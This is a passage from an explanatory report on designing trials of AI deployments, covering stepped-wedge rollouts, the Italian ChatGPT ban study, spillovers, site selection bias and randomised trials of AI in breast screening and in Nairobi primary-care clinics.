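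Suppose a benefits agency splits its offices into four groups and introduces an AI checking tool in one group each quarter. Better forms are already cutting the payment error rate by one percentage point a quarter at every office, and the tool cuts it by another point.

| Offices | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 10% | 8% (AI) | 7% (AI) | 6% (AI) | 5% (AI) |
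| Set B | 10% | 9% | 7% (AI) | 6% (AI) | 5% (AI) |
| Set C | 10% | 9% | 8% | 6% (AI) | 5% (AI) |
| Set D | 10% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 5% (AI) |

The average error rate is 9% in the cells without AI and 6% in the cells with it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute a three-point drop to the tool, three times its real effect. Comparing offices within the same quarter gives the correct drop of one point in quarters 2, 3 and 4. In quarter 2, for example, the rate is 8% with AI and 9% without it. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls comparisons within a period "vertical" and those before and after the switch "horizontal", and points out that the vertical ones preserve the randomisation.

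Researchers often use both kinds of comparison to get as much information as they can, but then they must allow for trends over time. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* examined ten completed analyses published between 2010 and 2014. All ten combined the two kinds, but only six reported how the outcome changed over time, and one made no allowance for time. Failing to allow for time would be especially serious in a trial of AI, because staff may be getting better at using their own chatbots over the same months.

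Carry-over can also occur, when people bring the effects of one condition into the next. *Designing a stepped wedge trial* distinguishes trials that follow the same people through the switch from those that enrol new people continuously and observe each under only one condition. Benefit claims could fit the continuous kind, since staff handle most of them entirely with the tool or entirely without it. Carry-over is harder to avoid with pupils, because a pupil who gets a chatbot in the spring brings habits from an autumn without one.

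*Five questions* also considers whether it is fair to make sites wait. If nobody seriously doubts the benefit, delaying some sites just to measure it is ethically unjustified. But if a phased rollout is inevitable, the design is valid and gives better evidence than most evaluations without randomisation. The benefit of AI is often in real doubt, which makes the wait easier to defend.

The end of the schedule is a bigger problem. Every office has the tool by quarter 5, so discovering a harm in quarter 3 changes the rollout only if someone has the power to cancel the remaining steps. Once every office has the tool, there is also no comparison group. In the table, set A can be compared with offices without the tool for three quarters, the longest of any set, so the rollout would not measure a harm that takes two years to develop.

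### Rollouts that nobody randomised

Most AI systems reach the public without a lottery to decide who gets them first. Researchers can still estimate their effects with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time among people who didn't get the system from the change among people who did. If errors fall from 12% to 8% at sites with AI and from 10% to 9% elsewhere, the estimated effect is a drop of three percentage points. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is valid only if they would have changed by the same amount without AI, an assumption known as parallel trends. It fails if, for example, a hospital's new director buys an AI system and hires more nurses in the same month.

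A natural experiment of this kind began on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block lasted until late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban began and four after.

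Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, except that Italian users resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. The ban seemed to help users with newer accounts, whom the researchers classed as less experienced. The share of these users who were productive on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from an average of roughly 23%, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they struggled to spot, though they could not rule out that it had merely been a distraction.

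Several checks support the parallel trends assumption. Before the ban, trends in activity did not differ significantly between Italy and the other countries. When the economists pretended that the ban had started a week earlier, or before Easter in 2022, they found no similar effect. The main results also held when they left out any one comparison country. Still, four days is a very short period for judging a trend.

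The results depended heavily on the choice of outcome. Kreitmeir and Raschky reported in the first version of their study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), that output in Italy fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. They measured output as releases of finished software by users who listed an employer or other organisation. These users' total activity showed no significant change. The 2024 paper, which replaced this version, had more users, an extra comparison country and different measures of output. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the ban, estimated an immediate fall in productivity of 8.7%. Differences in samples and measures may explain why these findings differ, but together the studies do not clearly show whether the ban hurt programmers.

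### When the comparison group uses AI anyway

The ban made ChatGPT harder to reach, but it did not create a group of programmers without AI. Italians had ways around it. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day after the ban began. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher that week. Rival chatbots such as Claude and Bard remained available, as did GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers.

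Contamination occurs when people at the comparison sites also use the AI system, and it shrinks the measured effect. If 60% of people at the AI sites use the system and 20% at the comparison sites do, the difference between the sites reflects only 40% of the effect of using it. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of that fraction, so the trial would need about six times as many people as one in which everybody at the AI sites used the system and nobody elsewhere did.

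Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that their estimates are a lower bound because some people evaded the ban. That would follow if those people went on working as before. But looking for a way around the ban takes time, and in 2023 the two economists thought this lost time was the likely cause of the drop in releases. Programmers who have never had ChatGPT don't lose time this way, so taking a tool away from people who rely on it isn't a clean test of what happens when people first receive it.

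The biology trial went much further to keep its groups apart. Hong and colleagues supplied the computers, blocked AI sites and AI summaries in search engines, and banned messaging apps. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. Few schools or offices could enforce such rules on people who carry phones, so a trial there measures what the official tool adds to whatever people already use. A school may want to know exactly that before buying a licence, but the result can make AI itself seem to have little effect.

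### Spillovers and effects of scale

Contamination happens when people in the comparison group use the system, but a spillover can reach them even if they never use it. The classic demonstration comes from France, where the labour ministry began paying private agencies in 2007 to give intensive job-search help to graduates under 30 who had been out of work for at least six months. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested whether the graduates who received this help were taking jobs from those who did not, in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013).

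The study used lotteries at two levels. The researchers grouped 235 local job markets into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned one area to offer help to none of its eligible job seekers, one to a quarter, one to half, one to three quarters and one to all. They then randomly picked the individuals within each area.

According to a 2013 summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised evaluations, graduates who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than graduates in the same areas who had not. An ordinary trial, which compares only these two groups, would have made the programme look successful. But the graduates who missed out were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than those in areas where nobody got the offer. Most of the apparent gain had therefore come at the expense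 of the graduates who missed out, and the remaining 0.4 points were statistically indistinguishable from zero. By 12 months, the difference between the two groups in the same areas had also disappeared.

The evidence for displacement is suggestive but not conclusive. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level, and Crépon and colleagues could not show that losses grew as more people received the offer. They attributed this partly to the small size of the eligible group, which made up on average only 19% of young job seekers. Raising the share of that group offered help from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than ten points. Only about a third of those offered help took it up. Displacement was clearer where jobs were scarce. In the most competitive markets, J-PAL estimates the neighbours' loss at 7.7 points.

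The same design would suit an AI writing aid for job applicants. Suppose 30% of job seekers find work within six months in towns without the aid. In towns where half of them get it, 32% of those with the aid find work and 28% of those without it. A trial confined to these towns would show a gain of four percentage points. But 30% of all job seekers there find work, the same as in towns without the aid, so the aid has only changed who gets the jobs. Towns where everyone has the aid would provide a further check.

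To avoid the weakness of the French study, the organisers should offer the aid to most of the people competing for the same jobs. They also need to choose areas where people compete for jobs mainly with others in the same area. That was a reasonable assumption in France, where only 17% of eligible young people who found work had to move for it. But applicants for remote work compete across a whole country, so for them it might be better to randomise occupations than towns.

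Spillovers can also make a system look worse than it is. If pupils with an AI tutor explain what they learned to classmates without one, both groups improve and the trial understates the benefit. Randomising whole schools would largely solve this.

Some effects appear only when nearly everyone in a country uses a system, so a trial in one area won't show them, even if everyone there has it. Employers might stop asking for cover letters once chatbots write most of them, but they won't change their hiring for a few trial towns. If a model used by ten hospitals fails, other hospitals can take their patients, but if every hospital used it, the same fault could hit all of them on the same day.

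### When the model changes during the trial

Even a well-designed trial may end up testing AI models that are already outdated. Four new frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) came out while the biology trial was running. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Their result therefore comes from a mixture of models, most of them already behind the best available when the trial ended. When they published it in February 2026, they pointed to newer systems built for biology and warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

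Model updates are a particular problem in a stepped-wedge trial. Offices that start late begin with a newer model than early offices did, so comparing the two groups' first quarters of use mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the start date. Comparing offices with and without AI in the same quarter is still fair, but each comparison applies only to the model in use that quarter.

The most direct way to handle updates is to keep one numbered version fixed for the whole trial. It is then clear which version the result applies to, but participants may spend a year with an outdated product, and developers may need to repair security flaws before the trial ends. Alternatively, the organizers can allow updates, record which version produced each answer, and decide beforehand how large a change must be before the system needs testing again. The trial then measures the service as people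 would receive it, but doesn't show that the next update will be as good.

In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional randomised trials are too slow and rigid for medical algorithms that keep changing. They favour designs based on adaptive platform trials, which stay open while treatments are added and removed under rules fixed in advance. In an AI trial, researchers could add new versions as new groups and drop those that perform poorly. Under the framework, hospitals also continuously monitor the model's accuracy and patient outcomes, and specified warning signs should lead to a new formal trial.

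Adaptive trials need more statistical care than fixed ones. Someone who checks the data five times as it accumulates, and declares an effect the first time it passes the usual 5% test, will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time, so the rules must require stronger evidence at each check. People given a new version must also be compared with others who entered the trial in the same period, since those who entered a year earlier may have had different care.

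Hong and colleagues conclude that biosecurity policy should rest on continuous testing of how people use AI rather than on a single verdict about current models. A trial every six months that covers several models at once could provide this. Testing three models together would take four groups of participants instead of six, because the models could share one comparison group. Between trials, developers would rely on quicker laboratory tests, which each new trial would help to check. This is reasonable for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. If people can download the model and run it themselves, the developer cannot reliably do that, so the trial would have to come before release.

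## Choosing where to test

A well-designed trial shows what an AI system did for the people who took part, but whether the result is useful elsewhere depends on which sector the organisers chose. A government has to pick one or two sectors from many, and the features that make a sector safe and convenient for a test tend to make it unlike the sectors that worry the government most.

### What makes a good test case

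The harm from a fault should be small, reversible and confined to the trial. For the same reason, the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model lets low-damage sectors adopt first. A clinic booking system is a safer place to start than a system that sets doses of a blood thinner, because a patient sent to the wrong clinic loses a morning and can be rebooked, while a patient given double the dose may die.

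It also helps if the sector already records the outcomes that matter. Old records show how much those outcomes normally vary, and the people running the trial can't easily change what gets counted. Clinics, for example, already log missed appointments. Schools record exam marks, but few record whether a pupil can still write an essay without a chatbot, so a trial to measure that would need its own tests at every school. The effects should also appear before the developer replaces the model.

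A sector also needs enough similar sites to form a comparison group, and what happens at one site should have little effect on the others. A country has thousands of pharmacies, which affect each other very little, but usually only one air traffic control service. There are many banks too, but one that trades with a new AI system can move prices for all the others.

Someone must have the authority to stop the trial and be able to use it without great harm to themselves. A hospital's medical director can often switch off a tool the same day. A minister who has announced the trial as a flagship policy also has the authority to stop it, but has a strong reason not to.

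Finally, the test case should resemble the sectors that the result is meant to inform. This resemblance affects external validity, which is how far a result holds outside the place, people and time of the trial. Weidinger and colleagues stress that context determines whether a capability does harm. A chatbot may make the same factual errors everywhere, but whether they mislead anyone depends on who is reading and whether the product warns them. The sectors should therefore be alike in how harm would arise, even if they differ in other ways. Renewing prescriptions and approving benefit claims look very different, yet in both a busy professional may stop checking recommendations that are usually right. Researchers could learn a good deal about that danger in one from a trial in the other.

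### Safe tests and informative tests

An organiser could meet every criterion except likeness by choosing a trivial task, such as appointment scheduling. Scheduling is safe partly because its mistakes are obvious. If a patient turns up and nobody is expecting her, the receptionist corrects the entry. A wrong prescription can look exactly like a right one, so safety depends on whether the doctor keeps checking. A scheduling trial hardly tests this, so a good result gives little reason to trust the system with prescriptions.

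An invented example puts numbers on the choice. A health ministry is deciding whether to let AI systems make routine treatment decisions, and it can afford one trial. It could hold the trial in appointment scheduling or in prescription renewal, a task that the American state of Utah has opened to an AI trial. It values each option as

value = chance the result transfers × chance it changes the decision × stakes − expected harm.

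A result transfers if it would also hold for the treatment decisions the ministry has in mind. The stakes are the gain from making the right choice about those decisions rather than the wrong one, set here at 100 units. The ministry thinks each trial has a 40% chance of changing its choice.

| Test case | Chance of transfer | Chance of changing the decision | Stakes | Expected harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
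| Appointment scheduling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Prescription renewal | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | 15 | 9 |

Prescription renewal ranks higher even though its trial is expected to cause fifteen times as much harm. Changing one number at a time shows how sensitive that ranking is to each.

| Number changed | In the example | Scheduling becomes the better test if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the prescription result transfers | 0.6 | below 0.45 |
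| Chance that the scheduling result transfers | 0.1 | above 0.25 |
| Expected harm of the prescription trial | 15 | above 21 |
| Chance of changing the decision, both trials | 0.4 | below 0.28 |
| Stakes, both trials | 100 | below 70 |

None of these changes is large, and nobody has measured the chance of transfer for a real pair of sectors, so the ranking is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Still, the last row shows that a ministry with modest plans for AI should test in the safe sector, and that neither trial is worth running if the stakes are below 25 units.

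The formula also counts a result that fails to transfer as useless, but a ministry that believes such a result may do damage. Suppose that each decision changed by a misleading result does 10 units of harm. Scheduling loses 0.9 × 0.4 × 10, or 3.6 units, and its value falls to −0.6. Prescription renewal loses only 1.6 and is still worth 7.4. On these numbers, the safe test, scheduling, is worse than no test because the ministry is likely to read too much into its result.

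The ministry could still run the scheduling trial first as a rehearsal. If it exposed faults in patient records or staff training, and fixing them cut the expected harm of the prescription trial from 15 units to 12, the rehearsal would prevent 3 units of harm while causing 1, even if none of its findings about scheduling applied to prescriptions. The prescription trial may still be unacceptable despite a high total, because the 15 units of harm fall on the patients in the trial while most of the benefit goes to other people.

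### Early sites are rarely typical

After picking a sector, the organisers still have to choose sites within it. Some of the best evidence on how this choice goes wrong comes from an American energy-saving programme. A company called Opower sends households a letter that compares their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar-sized homes and suggests ways to save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collects the results of 111 randomised trials of the letter, covering 8.6 million households served by 58 electricity companies. Meters recorded electricity use, and in the average programme fewer than 1% of households opted out in the first year.

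At the first ten sites, which had about 508,000 households, the letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.7% over the first year. At the 101 sites that followed, the average cut was 1.26%. Ten large trials in different parts of the country would persuade most officials, but relying on these ten would have led them to overestimate the savings at later sites.

Allcott then adjusted the early results for differences between households. One of his two methods predicted a cut of about 1.9% at the later sites, which was less accurate than the unadjusted forecast. The method gave a higher forecast because more homes at the later sites had electric heating, and such homes save more. But something else about those sites reduced the savings. For a national programme, the two methods would have overstated the first year's savings by between $560 million and $920 million.

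This can happen without anyone rigging the choice of early sites. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 electricity companies to sign up ten, starting with personal contacts and companies they thought would be interested. Early partners tended to serve richer and more environmentally minded customers, who also responded more to the letters. Investor-owned companies mostly waited for the first results, and their customers saved less. Many partners also began with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut. An AI firm looking for its first ten hospitals would probably recruit them the same way, and the hospitals that agreed would tend to have tidy records and a keen senior doctor.

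A letter is a much simpler product than an AI system, and Opower sent nearly the same one everywhere. An AI tool's results depend far more on local staff and software, so its early sites could be even less typical. Allcott describes a similar problem in medicine. Two large trials in the 1990s tested surgery for hardening of the carotid artery in the neck, and accepted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The surgery did well in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. Later research found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been better for some patients.

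Testing on early volunteers can also underestimate how much AI would help elsewhere. A hospital that volunteers early may already have good software and skilled staff, and so gain less from an AI system than a hospital with neither.

### Policy experiments in China

Officials who run a test site may have more at stake than an electricity company does. Since the 1980s, Chinese ministries have tested many policies in selected places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, traced 633 of these experiments through 19,812 government documents. China's planning commission asks for sites that are "fairly representative", but in 81% of the experiments the test sites were richer on average than the places left out. In half of all experiments, the gap was statistically significant at the 10% level.

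Ambition and favouritism partly explain why test sites were unrepresentative. Local leaders who took part in successful experiments were more likely to be promoted, and cities joined more experiments when their leaders had better prospects of promotion. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned 29% more experiments to that province. Sites were closer to representative when the central government assigned them than when it invited volunteers.

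Local governments also tried harder during the experiment, spending about 5% more on the policy area. Other places did not raise their spending when the policy reached them. Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller in the rest of the country than at the test sites. That estimate is less reliable than the finding about rich places, because many things affect a county's growth and the policies were not assigned at random.

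The central government could have adjusted for all this when it interpreted the results, but it seems to have done so only partly. Some test counties received windfalls from land sales that had nothing to do with the policy being tested. If a county's land revenue doubled because of such a windfall, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. This is the harmful mistake from the invented example, in which a result that doesn't transfer changes the decision anyway. The version that Wang and Yang published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025 also includes the findings on site selection and extra effort, and the conclusion that the government misread its experiments.

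Testing in poorer places can reveal harms that don't appear in richer ones, as one reform showed. From 2003, the government let some provinces manage county budgets directly instead of going through the cities in between. The first counties to take part were relatively rich, and such counties gained, so the results from the first few years alone would have looked mostly positive. Poorer counties, which dominated later rounds, did worse than before. Wang and Yang project that a national rollout would have had no net effect, because losses in some counties would have cancelled gains in others. The experiment ended in 2015 and the reform never went national.

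Wang and Yang cite research that found little of this bias in the choice of test sites among American states that lead on new policies, or in trials of cash transfers and small loans started by two research networks. Their own evidence is most relevant to AI trials whose success would advance the careers of the people running them.

China has also set up test areas for AI. China Daily's *China to build 20 new AI innovative development pilot zones* (2019) reported a plan for about 20 zones by 2023. In *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone*, the Ministry of Science and Technology told the zones to test policies and regulations. In its 2020 revision, the ministry asked for experience "that can be replicated and scaled".

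The published evaluations do not show whether that experience would work elsewhere. Peng and Cai, in *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience*, compared changes in 283 cities between 2010 and 2023 and attribute a rise of 0.038 in a composite index of urban resilience to the zones. Their estimate is valid only if cities with zones would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other cities, which is doubtful if the ministry favoured cities that were already improving faster. Each zone also combines several local policies, so a ministry could not use even a sound estimate of the zone's effect to decide which AI system to extend and which to withdraw. SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, describes separate guidelines for "AI social experiments", which call for observing the effects of particular AI applications. Those experiments could be more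 useful, provided they also measure places without the application.

### Drawing sites from a list

The most direct remedy is to list every site that might eventually use the system and choose the test sites at random, so that a short-staffed rural clinic is as likely to be chosen as a university hospital. Results across Allcott's 111 sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so the average of ten sites drawn at random would typically miss the overall average by about 0.14 points. The actual first ten sites averaged about 0.4 points higher than the later ones.

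If only two or three sites are chosen by lottery, they may all be similar. Suppose six clinics differ mainly in the share of their patients who are over 65, which is 10%, 12% and 14% at three of them and 40%, 42% and 44% at the others. Two clinics drawn at random will both come from the same set of three 40% of the time, and the trial will then provide no evidence about the other set. Drawing one clinic from each set prevents this. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) describes this method, called stratified random sampling, and explains how to handle refusals by replacing a site that declines with another from the same set.

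Many sites may refuse to take part. Allcott notes that evaluators of an American job-training programme in the 1980s hoped to choose sites at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed. In the invented example, replacing the clinics that refuse keeps the mix of ages right, but the clinics that agree may still be keener or better run.

Organisers can also choose sites deliberately. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) develops a rule that guards against the worst case. The k-median problem is to pick a given number of test sites that minimise the total distance from every other site to its nearest test site, where distance measures how much two sites differ. For two test sites among the six clinics, the solution is the clinics at 12% and 42%.

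Researchers disagree about whether choosing test sites deliberately works better than choosing them at random. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) used data from South Asia to compare policies based on experiments at different sites. Policies were much less efficient when sites were chosen at random, or for their large expected effects, than when they were chosen optimally. But in a simulation reported in *AExGym* (2024), random sites were better than an optimal-design method at predicting whether effects elsewhere would be positive or negative. A likely reason is that deliberate choice works well when the organisers know which features of a site matter, and with a new AI system they usually don't. For example, they may match clinics on age when the quality of the records matters more. They can still use what they do know by grouping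 sites into a few broad sets and choosing at random within each.

Whatever the selection method, the test sites should include some where the system is likely to struggle, such as a clinic with poor records and a sceptical manager. These sites will be rare among early adopters, but a national rollout would include many of them.

Testing in two unlike sectors can help distinguish problems specific to one sector from those likely to recur elsewhere. If staff in both prescription renewal and benefit claims stop checking the system's output after a month, the problem probably comes from how people work with AI and will occur in other sectors too. If the system overlooks dangerous drug combinations, that is little evidence of how it will perform on benefit claims. Two sectors are still a very small sample, and when their results disagree, the ministry has to judge which one a third sector resembles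 more.

### When only strong sites can start safely

Strong volunteer sites are sometimes the only safe place to begin. A hospital with specialist pharmacists can catch a wrong dose that would reach the patient at an understaffed clinic. Starting there can also make economic sense. Allcott notes that beginning with the most responsive people gives the best return when a programme can grow only slowly or nobody is sure that it works. If a system is forced on unwilling sites, staff who resent it may use it badly. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) found in *Laboratories of Autocracy* that China's turn towards central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation of policies, often at an economic cost.

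A trial at strong sites is better at ruling a system out than at showing that it is ready for everyone. If the system harms patients where pharmacists check every prescription, weaker clinics shouldn't have it. A trial that finds no benefit is less conclusive, since a clinic without specialists might gain from advice that a university hospital doesn't need. If the system does well, the pharmacists' checks may be much of the reason. The decision rule can allow for this by requiring a second trial after success at volunteer sites, before anyone decides on national use. The second trial would use sites drawn from the full list, with extra supervision where staff are few.

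## Randomised trials in clinics

Researchers have tested AI in randomised trials more often in medicine than in any other sector, largely because hospitals already have most of what these trials need. Hospitals routinely record diagnoses, admissions and deaths, so researchers can follow thousands of patients without building a separate system. An ethics committee must approve the study, and a public register shows which outcomes the researchers promised to measure. For many devices and all new drugs, a regulator can also refuse permission to sell.

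Jin, Noseworthy and Yao (2024), in *Assessing Artificial Intelligence Solution Effectiveness*, recommend pragmatic trials, which test a tool under ordinary care and use routine records as data. These records limit what a trial can measure, because hospitals may define the same complication differently. Deaths from any cause are easy to count at every hospital, but an AI tool has to be very good to change the number noticeably.

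Jin and colleagues argue that many AI tools might not need the three phases of trials that a new drug goes through before approval, because tools that only advise a clinician carry less risk. That is reasonable as long as clinicians keep checking the advice. Jin and colleagues also want researchers to check that staff find the tool usable before starting a large trial, which researchers often neglect to do. The British stethoscope trial, in which clinicians seldom used the device, shows why this step matters.

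### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) in a screening programme, and Lund University says breast radiologists are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could take over some of this work without more cancers being missed. It ran at four sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), the trial's report on the cancers it detected.

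*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that, between April 2021 and December 2022, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two methods of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

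The results came out in three stages, which Sánchez (2026) sets out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

| Outcome | Women included | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, interim analysis | 80,033 | 6.1 per 1,000 | 5.1 per 1,000 |
| Cancers found at screening, full analysis | 105,915 | 6.4 per 1,000 | 5.0 per 1,000 |
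| Cancers that appeared after screening | 105,915 | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Share of all these cancers caught at screening | 105,915 | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI also cut the number of readings by 44%. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result.

The first two rows were available well before the third, but they could not settle whether the system was safe. An AI that finds more slow-growing cancers may still miss fast-growing ones, and nobody knows about a missed cancer until it causes a lump or another symptom. Doctors call it an interval cancer if it is found between two screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains that Sweden invites most women every 18 months to two years. The researchers therefore had to wait until about the end of 2024 to count interval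 cancers among the last women to join the trial. They published the result in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman took part. Fosset and colleagues call conventional trials too slow for AI because of delays like this.

The main test was whether AI was non-inferior to standard reading, which the researchers defined as a rate of interval cancers no more than 20% higher. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI passed narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The trial doesn't establish that, because the confidence interval also includes no reduction and an increase of up to 18%.

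The benefit of finding extra cancers at screening is also unclear. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the period that followed. Because women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the remaining 1.2 per 1,000 are probably cancers that standard reading would have found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may have helped. Others may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have troubled the woman if undetected.

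An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were invasive but small and had not reached the lymph nodes. This makes overdiagnosis less likely but doesn't rule it out. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds would help, since the gap between the groups should close if AI was only finding the same cancers earlier.

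Kristina Lång, who led the research, wanted those later rounds and a study of cost-effectiveness before AI was widely used, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*. Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark had already adopted AI, mainly because they were short of staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. A 44% cut in readings with no clear loss of safety may be reason enough to adopt AI for a programme that cannot find enough radiologists, even if finding the extra cancers turns out to bring little benefit. But *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* warns that the benefits depend on the tool and how staff use it. A programme that buys a different system therefore cannot assume it will get the Swedish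 result.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice rather than a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced AI Consult, an assistant that uses a language model to check the officer's notes.

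In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to ask for advice and did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, ran in the background. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Officers had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore it.

Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The software also checked the other officers' notes without showing them the results, so the researchers could compare how many alerts each group left unresolved. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, chose a colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and told officers how their figures compared with everyone else's. The share fell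 to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the seven weeks after coaching began, officers with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. In the month before coaching, officers with AI made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could easily have been chance.

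The doctors identified these errors from notes, without seeing the patients. Officers with AI wrote longer notes, which might earn a better rating for the same care. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than they would by chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

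Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One report in the AI group concerned a baby who died after the tool had produced several red alerts about breathing and oxygen. This happened early in the study, when alerts did not always appear, and the officer may never have seen them.

### The second Penda trial

Four days after the first study ended, all 16 clinics began a trial that measured patients' health better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and PATH, a global health charity, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

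Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which patients had been in the AI group, then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported the adjusted result as "a 23% decrease in treatment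 failures". The adjustment is sensible, but a result that changes direction with it is weak evidence of benefit.

The notes improved again. The family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. They also judged 92% of 1,000 sampled red alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so.

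One possible reason why better notes did not clearly improve health is that officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the alerts reviewed, and this time nobody gave them extra encouragement to use the tool. Sánchez describes a similar problem in a randomised trial with written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%.

Another possible reason is carry-over from the first study. If the second study randomised officers without regard to their earlier group, about half of the first study's officers in the new control group had just spent up to 11 weeks with AI Consult. Anything they had learned from it would make the two groups more alike.

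Two weeks may also be too short to capture some of the tool's benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart problem. Treating it could matter enormously to the boy without changing anything the trial measured in 14 days, though one case can't show how often the tool helps.

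The trial had most of medicine's usual safeguards. The researchers registered it publicly, an ethics committee approved it, and an independent safety board reviewed it after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping it. But Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool fell outside its remit, so no regulator could refuse the tool. That power is one of the main reasons for holding such trials in medicine.

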